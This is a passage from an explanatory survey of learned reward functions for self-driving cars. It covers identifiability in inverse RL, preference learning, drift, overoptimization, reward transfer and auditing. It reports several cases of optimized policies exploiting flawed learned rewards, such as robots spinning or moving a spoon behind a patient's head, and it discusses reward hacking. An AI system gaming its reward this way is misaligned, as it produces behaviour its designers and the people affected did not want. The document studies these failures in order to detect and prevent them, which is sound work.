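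Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data cannot reveal how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, the learned reward may give that action any average value in a new environment where those outcomes have different probabilities. A reward learned in a simulator is then not guaranteed to value actions correctly on real roads. The proof assumes that the reward can depend freely on the outcome of each action. A weighted sum of features with a single collision weight for all roads excludes many of these rewards, but this helps only if the features are right.

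The table shows what different kinds of data leave open in a fixed environment.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Drives by a perfect optimizer | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in the situations the driver visits |
| Drives by a noisily rational driver | Potential shaping, redistribution, and any reward for events the driver cannot reach |
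| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and any reward for events out of reach |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes in the row above, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the rewards for impossible events |

Comparisons can reveal redistribution because people see how each trajectory turns out and can judge a pass with a swerve separately from one without.

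How often people choose the worse of two trajectories also shows how large the reward gap between them is, whereas error-free answers would show only which one has the higher reward. To measure the gap this way, an engineer would have to ask the same questions many times and know exactly how the error rate depends on the gap. In Basu and colleagues' study, that relationship varied with the type of question.

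The result for fragments is the least realistic because it includes comparisons between a single moment of driving and nothing at all, which few people could answer sensibly.

A driver modeled as noisily rational occasionally tries every action, including driving into a wall. With unlimited data, the recordings would therefore include enough crashes to determine the reward for crashing under the assumed noise, but real recordings contain few or no crashes.

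### Learning from a second environment

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how observing people in more than one environment can help identify the reward. It also assumes a noisily rational driver. Suppose a single environment has 1,000 possible situations with five actions each. The reward function then consists of 5,000 unknown numbers, but the driver's choice probabilities supply only 4,000 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each situation have to add up to 1.

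The missing 1,000 numbers are the values of the situations, meaning how much the driver expects to gain from each one onwards. An engineer can choose any values and find a reward that explains the driving:

reward of an action = noise level × log(probability of the action) + value of the current situation − γ × average value of the next situation

A driver who slows down well before a junction may like driving slowly or may expect a benefit later. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted, which would favor the first explanation.

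Data from a second environment can separate the two. If the same person drives on dry and icy roads, the same action has different results on each, and the reward must fit both sets of choices. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the reward is determined except for a constant added to every step. Data from two drivers with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough.

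Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which driving is best on an endless drive, but it can if the trip might end early. For example, adding −1 per second makes a shorter trip more attractive, even if it ends in a crash.

The assumptions are hard to meet on real roads. Ice changes the environment, but it may also make drivers more cautious, which changes the reward. Drivers in a hurry may have a different discount factor, but their reward probably changes too, because delay matters more or less to them. The engineer also has to know the noise level, the discount factors and the choice probabilities in every situation, including rare ones. Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation can be unstable, since small errors in the estimated probabilities have large effects when the two environments provide nearly the same information. Rewards for situations the driver can never reach remain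 undetermined.

### Preferences or mistakes?

All these results assume that the engineer knows how the driver turns preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward combined with a decision process, where the decision process includes all the person's biases and errors. For any reward and any behavior, some decision process would produce that behavior from that reward.

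At least three combinations explain a driver who always keeps their distance:

- The driver dislikes closeness and acts accordingly.
- The driver likes closeness but always does the opposite of what they want.
- The driver wants nothing in particular and keeps their distance out of habit.

These combinations can predict the same driving in every scene, so more varied scenes don't help tell them apart. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination. Reversing both the reward and the decision process takes very little extra code, so the second combination is about as simple as the first. The explanation that a driver wants nothing and follows a fixed policy is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations of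 human behavior are more complex.

They conclude that engineers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behavior, which observation alone cannot supply. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Hardly anyone would object to it excluding drivers who always act against their own wishes.

Less extreme cases are more of a problem for driving. An engineer cannot use recordings alone to tell the earlier driver, who perceived every vehicle as half as close, from one who judges distance accurately but has different weights, and both explanations are plausible. Testing how well the driver judges distance could separate them, but the recordings don't include such a test. Asking the driver provides more evidence, though the engineer still has to assume how the answers relate to what the driver wants.

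### Can more data or better assumptions help?

More varied scenes resolve the ambiguity about E and F. With weights of 1.367 and 0.633, a noisily rational driver chooses E 52% of the time, compared with 29% for weights of 6.367 and 5.633. A few dozen recordings of that scene would usually be enough to tell the two pairs of weights apart.

Adding trajectory D to the first scene would help much less. Its closeness of 0.1 and delay of 0.95 add up to 1.05, barely different from the sum for A, B and C. A driver with the first pair of weights would choose D 31% of the time, and one with the second pair 26%, so an engineer would need several hundred recordings to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues warn about this instability. Combining scenes assumes that a driver's weights are the same in all of them. Varied scenes also don't determine the collision weight if drivers avoid collisions in every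 one.

With preference queries, an engineer can ask about E and F directly instead of waiting for the scene to occur. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward if each source rules out some rewards that the other does not. But they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggest combining data from several environments.

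Queries can also include collisions, which are rare in recordings. An engineer could ask whether a person would accept a long delay to avoid a minor collision. The answer would give some information about the collision weight, but asking about a small risk of collision again runs into the problem that people judge such risks poorly.

Another option is to use a hand-made reward to fill in whatever the data don't determine. Suppose an engineer's own weights are 3 and 2, and a weak penalty discourages moving away from them. The recordings then set the difference between the weights at about 0.733, while the sum stays at 5, so the weights become about 2.87 and 2.13. With these weights, the planner chooses F. Volkswagen's runs that started from an expert's weights may also have kept some of the expert's choices in this way.

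This approach at least shows where the part of the reward that the data don't determine comes from. But the hand-made reward has the most influence where the data are weakest, so its errors there remain. For example, if an engineer started with the tiny collision penalty in the published CARLA reward and trained only on collision-free candidates, learning would never correct that penalty.

An engineer can also avoid choosing a single reward. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed Bayesian IRL, which combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over rewards. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this approach among the responses to ambiguity. A planner that keeps both pairs of weights can detect that they agree on the first scene and disagree about E and F. It could then choose the more cautious trajectory,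 or the engineers could collect data on scenes where the weights disagree.

The distribution depends on the engineer's assumptions. If the engineer initially considers both pairs equally likely, recordings of the first scene never change that. Averaging the two pairs gives weights of 3.867 and 3.133, which favor F because the second pair has larger weights and so dominates the average. The distribution also leaves out any reward the engineer didn't consider, such as one that uses a feature the engineer left out.

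The ambiguity matters little if the car drives well and the planner keeps the same candidates, safety filter and kind of roads. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee holds even if their algorithm never recovers the expert's reward. Skalse and colleagues also consider most of the ambiguity harmless if the goal is an optimal policy for the environment in which the data were collected. But if the reward only has to work under those conditions, learning it loses its main advantage over imitation learning, which is that a reward could also work elsewhere.

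It is also hard to tell whether a planner's behavior matches the expert's closely enough. Arora and Doshi point out that two policies can differ in a single situation and have very different results. For example, a planner might match the expert everywhere except when turning left across oncoming traffic. They therefore recommend measuring how much less reward the learned policy receives than the expert's. This requires the expert's true reward, so it works in experiments where researchers wrote the reward themselves, but not with recordings of real drivers.

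## How learned rewards fail in new situations, and how to test them

A reward can explain every recording and still lead to bad driving in situations the recordings don't cover. Researchers call such a difference between training and use distribution shift. It can cause three kinds of failure:

- Drift: a policy that copies a driver makes a small error, reaches a situation the driver was never in, and has no example to follow.
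- Wrong scores: a reward model misjudges a trajectory unlike those it learned from.
- Over-optimization: a planner looks for the highest score, so it tends to pick trajectories whose scores are too high.

Most experiments on these failures used games, simulated robots or language models, not cars. In those settings, researchers can write the true reward themselves and check the learned one against it.

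### Drift in a copied policy

Suppose a policy makes ten steering decisions per second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in situations that appear in the recorded driving. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions, so the policy makes 0.06 mistakes on average if it recovers from each one immediately. Now suppose the first mistake puts two wheels over the lane line, where no recorded driver has been, and the policy gets every later decision wrong. It then makes about 18 mistakes on average in a one-minute drive and about 69 in a two-minute drive, almost four times as many.

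*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier general result that a policy with error probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters can make up to T² × ε mistakes in T steps. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learned policy drive, has the expert give the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and adds these examples to the training data.

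One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space. When the learner only copied recorded expert laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples in each, the kart no longer fell off.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm a single mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately. The harm is small when a car is 30 centimetres off the lane center, but large when it has braked too late for a stationary queue. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert.

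A planner with a learned reward has some protection against drift, because it can compare ways of getting back on course. Phan-Minh and colleagues report that DriveIRL's candidate trajectories pull the car towards the lane center, which made it less important to train on artificially disturbed situations. However, this protection comes from the hand-written trajectory generator and would be the same with a hand-written reward.

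### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose people compare clips of a car passing vehicles that are all parked on the right. People prefer the drives that leave more room, which in these clips are the ones further to the left. A reward for being further left then fits every answer, just as a reward for clearance does. But on a street with vehicles parked on the left, a planner using the reward for being further left would steer towards them.

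In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced such errors in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they used a known true reward to label about 52,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained a policy on the reward model.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
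|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training examples. The reward model learned to score the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored even better than feeding. In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with success in the training data, and the robot learned to spin.

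The learned rewards scored these failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards and not in the policy training.

Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that make such errors worse:

- Irrelevant inputs: removing joint angles and speeds greatly improved the reaching robot.
- Noisy answers: success dropped sharply while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. One model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than another with 98.5%.
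- Hidden causes: when the feeding robot's reward model could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without observing the food, so the missing information prevented the robot from learning the right reward but not from doing the task. Something similar could happen in driving if passengers dislike a ride because a pedestrian jumped back, but the recorded features include only positions and speeds. The learned reward could then account for the dislike only through recorded features, such as the car's speed.

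### When the optimizer finds the errors

A wrong score causes harm only when something acts on it. In the example of the slow vehicle, suppose a person has compared only A, B and C, and weights of 2 on closeness and 1 on delay fit all the answers. The planner can also stop in its lane, which has a closeness of 0. If the delay scale ends at 1, stopping scores −1.0, compared with −1.2 for A. The car therefore stops in the road, even though the reward ranks every pair as the person did.

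Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on most of them. As they optimized against a smaller model, the true score first rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest learned score, the true score followed

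true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized choice has moved from the original policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = α / (2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance.

More comparisons and larger reward models improved true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing divergence had only the same effect as stopping earlier. Both results come from language models, but a driving reward with four features needs far fewer comparisons.

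Random error explains only part of the pattern. If the true scores and the errors vary equally, half of the best candidate's apparent lead is real on average. Further optimization would then raise the true score less than the learned score, but would not lower it. Gao and colleagues infer that their reward models also made another kind of error, such as very large errors in rare cases.

Such errors can go unnoticed when a policy is trained together with its reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze learned rewards and used each to train a new policy from scratch. Their main test was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The longer the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran, but the worse the new policies did.

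McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons contained too much good running and too little of the transition from bad running to good. A driving reward fitted mostly to a competent planner's small flaws could have the same gap. It might rank two smooth lane changes correctly but give no useful guidance to a new policy that still weaves across the road.

In a second test, a policy earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Single reward networks sometimes gave high scores to places in the other room, which had few training examples. Averaging five networks removed this problem because their errors partly canceled out. The researchers warn that averaging may not work for larger tasks.

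Retraining can work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and all three policies did almost as well as possible. But the glucose policy got worse with much longer training.

### Why a fixed list of candidates helps

DriveIRL's learned score only ranks the 50 to 150 trajectories that the generator proposes. For a choice among n random candidates, Gao and colleagues use

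KL divergence = log n − (n − 1) / n

This gives 4.0 for 150 candidates and 7.3 for the 4,000 in Volkswagen's planner. These limits are approximate, because the formula assumes independent random draws, while planners lay out their candidates systematically. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each training step starts from the policy the previous one produced.

Suppose one in a million possible trajectories has a falsely high score. A search through a million random trajectories finds at least one of these 63% of the time, while a random list of 150 contains one only 0.015% of the time. But a planner that chooses from a new list ten times per second uses 36,000 lists an hour. If the lists were independent, about five of them would contain such a trajectory.

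Using the same candidate generator in training and driving gives better protection. Maximum-entropy training lowers the score of any candidate that the model rates too highly compared with the expert's choice, so common scoring errors among the candidates tend to show up during training. Changing the generator weakens this protection, even if the scoring network stays the same.

A short list of candidate trajectories can leave out good ones, and Motional found that DriveIRL's list sometimes contained no comfortable trajectory. TreeIRL runs a much larger search, but it guides that search with a hand-written reward, so it doesn't use the learned score on many more candidates.

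How long a list can usefully be depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true score grows roughly with

√(smaller of KL divergence and log of the number of comparisons)

In tests on language models with up to 300,000 comparisons, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. By this rule, a list of candidates ten times as long needs about ten times as many comparisons to be worthwhile. Going from 150 to 1,500 candidates would then raise the possible gain by only about a quarter. The theory treats every answer's quality as independent, but trajectories share features, so one comparison of trajectories can provide information about many others.

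### Does a learned reward transfer better than a copied policy?

The main argument for learning a reward instead of copying a policy is that a reward should transfer better to a changed environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) tested this with a method called AIRL.

AIRL trains a policy alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's. The discriminator calculates its score from

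reward of the current state + γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

The last two terms are the potential shaping described in the previous section. They can absorb bonuses that fit only the training environment. To transfer the reward, the researchers keep only the first term and train a new policy on it.

In one test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs.

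| What carried over to the disabled robot | Score |
|---|---|
| Copied policy | −58.8 |
| Reward from an older adversarial method | −43.4 |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy had run almost perfectly on four legs but did not move forwards on two. With AIRL's reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl, but it reached only 41% of the score achievable with the true reward.

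This comparison favors the learned reward, because the robot could practice with its disabled legs while the copied policy received no further training. But practice alone was not enough, since the robot also retrained with the older method's reward and failed. For a car, practice would require a realistic simulator of the new city. A planner that searches for a new plan in every cycle needs no retraining, but it must correctly predict how other road users in that city behave.

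The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward, apart from a constant, also needs several assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state, not on the action.
- Every action has one certain outcome.
- The environment connects its states closely enough for the algorithm to separate reward from potential.
- The expert acts optimally, apart from the random variation that the maximum-entropy model allows.

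A driving reward usually penalizes jerk, which is a change between states. An engineer could add the current acceleration and jerk to the state so that a reward without actions can penalize jerk, but leaving the actions out can lower performance. On HalfCheetah, with no change to the environment, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. One likely reason is that HalfCheetah's true reward depends on actions, as McKinney and colleagues note.

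*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how recovering a transferable reward also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy and the structure of the environment.

Even a perfectly recovered reward transfers to a new place only if people there want the same thing as the people it was learned from. A car that moves from Las Vegas to Naples may need a different goal, unlike a robot that loses two legs, whose goal stays the same. Knox and colleagues point out that preferences and driving culture vary by region, so a company may need several reward functions, or one that takes the region as an input.

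The driving results described earlier do not settle the question. Wu and colleagues found that their weights transferred to a new road well for merging but poorly for free driving, and they did not test a copied policy. VLM-RL's policies did worse in the hardest unfamiliar town, but the researchers did not retrain them there, so the result is weak evidence of how well the reward itself transfers.

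### Auditing a learned reward

Engineers can run Knox and colleagues' sanity checks on a learned reward before any car uses it. To compare the scores for crashing and staying parked, they should put both in the same scene. Maximum-entropy training leaves an additive constant undetermined in each scene, so scores from different scenes may not be comparable.

The indifference point needs a third trajectory that succeeds. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

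accepted crash risk = (score of success − score of waiting) / (score of success − score of crash)

With weights of 1 on closeness, 2 on delay and 10 on collisions, waiting behind the slow vehicle scores −2, squeezing past scores −1.1, and trajectory X, which hits the vehicle, scores −11. The accepted risk is 0.9 / 9.9, or 9%, which is one crash for every ten successful passes. The collision weight would have to be about 900,000 to lower the accepted risk to one crash in a million attempts. Adding a constant to all three scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the accepted risk, so the check works on learned scores that have no natural unit.

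The design of some networks limits how low the accepted risk can be. In the earlier example of DriveIRL's scoring, with one weight of 3 and five of 1, the scores of any two trajectories differ by at most 16 points. If passing scores half a point more than waiting, the accepted risk is at least 3%. The car has a safety filter to guard against this, but the score would be a dangerous reward for training a policy without such a filter.

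Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes in the reward by starting from observed bad behavior. Suppose the car swings wide before every bend. An engineer edits the trajectory just enough to remove the swing, then scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the swing. If the edited version scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly, and the planner failed to find or choose the better trajectory.

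An engineer can find missing features by changing something people care about while keeping the measured features the same. For example, if two trajectories are identical except that one crosses a solid line, and both get the same score, the reward doesn't account for the rule against crossing it. Knox and colleagues list fuel, wear on the vehicle, the law, and effects on people outside the car among the things a driving reward may need to cover.

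It is harder to know what a reward network measures when its input is camera images. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score. In a simple grid world, a learned reward closely matched the true one on the training scenes but used a different rule. When the grid world was changed to include an object that destroyed the goal, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object.

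Engineers can also measure how often the reward ranks trajectories as people do. One common measure is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* and DriveJudge, both discussed earlier, are recent attempts to measure agreement with human preferences. A reward that agrees with people on 97 of 100 pairs has a tau of 0.94. But high agreement doesn't guarantee that a reward will work. Tien and colleagues' three rewards agreed with 93% to 98% of comparisons, and two of them led to almost complete failure. An average also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the pair is two gentle stops or a stop and a crash.

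The choice of test pairs matters as much as the number of agreements. Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one. Rewards learned from noisy answers seemed closer to the true one on the training data than those learned from perfect answers, but they were further from it in the situations that the optimized policies reached. An audit should therefore include the trajectories the planner chooses after optimization, paired with good human drives of the same scene.

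Closed-loop simulation supplies such trajectories and the situations caused by the planner's own errors. DriveDPO, for example, scored well on NAVSIM's short trajectories but failed most of Bench2Drive's closed-loop routes. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so this gap does not reflect drift alone.

### How trial and error returns

Phan-Minh and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning rewards by hand because improving one behavior often makes another worse. With a learned reward, the algorithm sets the weights, but engineers still choose the features, the recordings and the candidates. If they watch the car drive badly, remove some clips, add a feature and train again, they are still tuning the reward by trial and error. The resulting reward can suit only the scenes the team looked at, even if they had a good reason for the changes, as when Motional excluded unsafe demonstrations.

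Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a reward, and each leads to failures in 1% of all possible scenes. On the same 1,000 test scenes, we would expect each version to lead to about ten failures, but the luckiest may lead to only about five. The team would pick that version and report a failure rate of about 0.5%, half the true rate.

Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward if observing the driving helped the designer understand what good driving is. For example, a designer could add a feature for distance to cyclists after a near miss shows that the reward doesn't account for them, but not only because one training run scored better with it. To find out whether such changes help beyond the scenes that prompted them, the team needs test scenes, preferably from another city, that nobody has used to choose features, clips or candidates.
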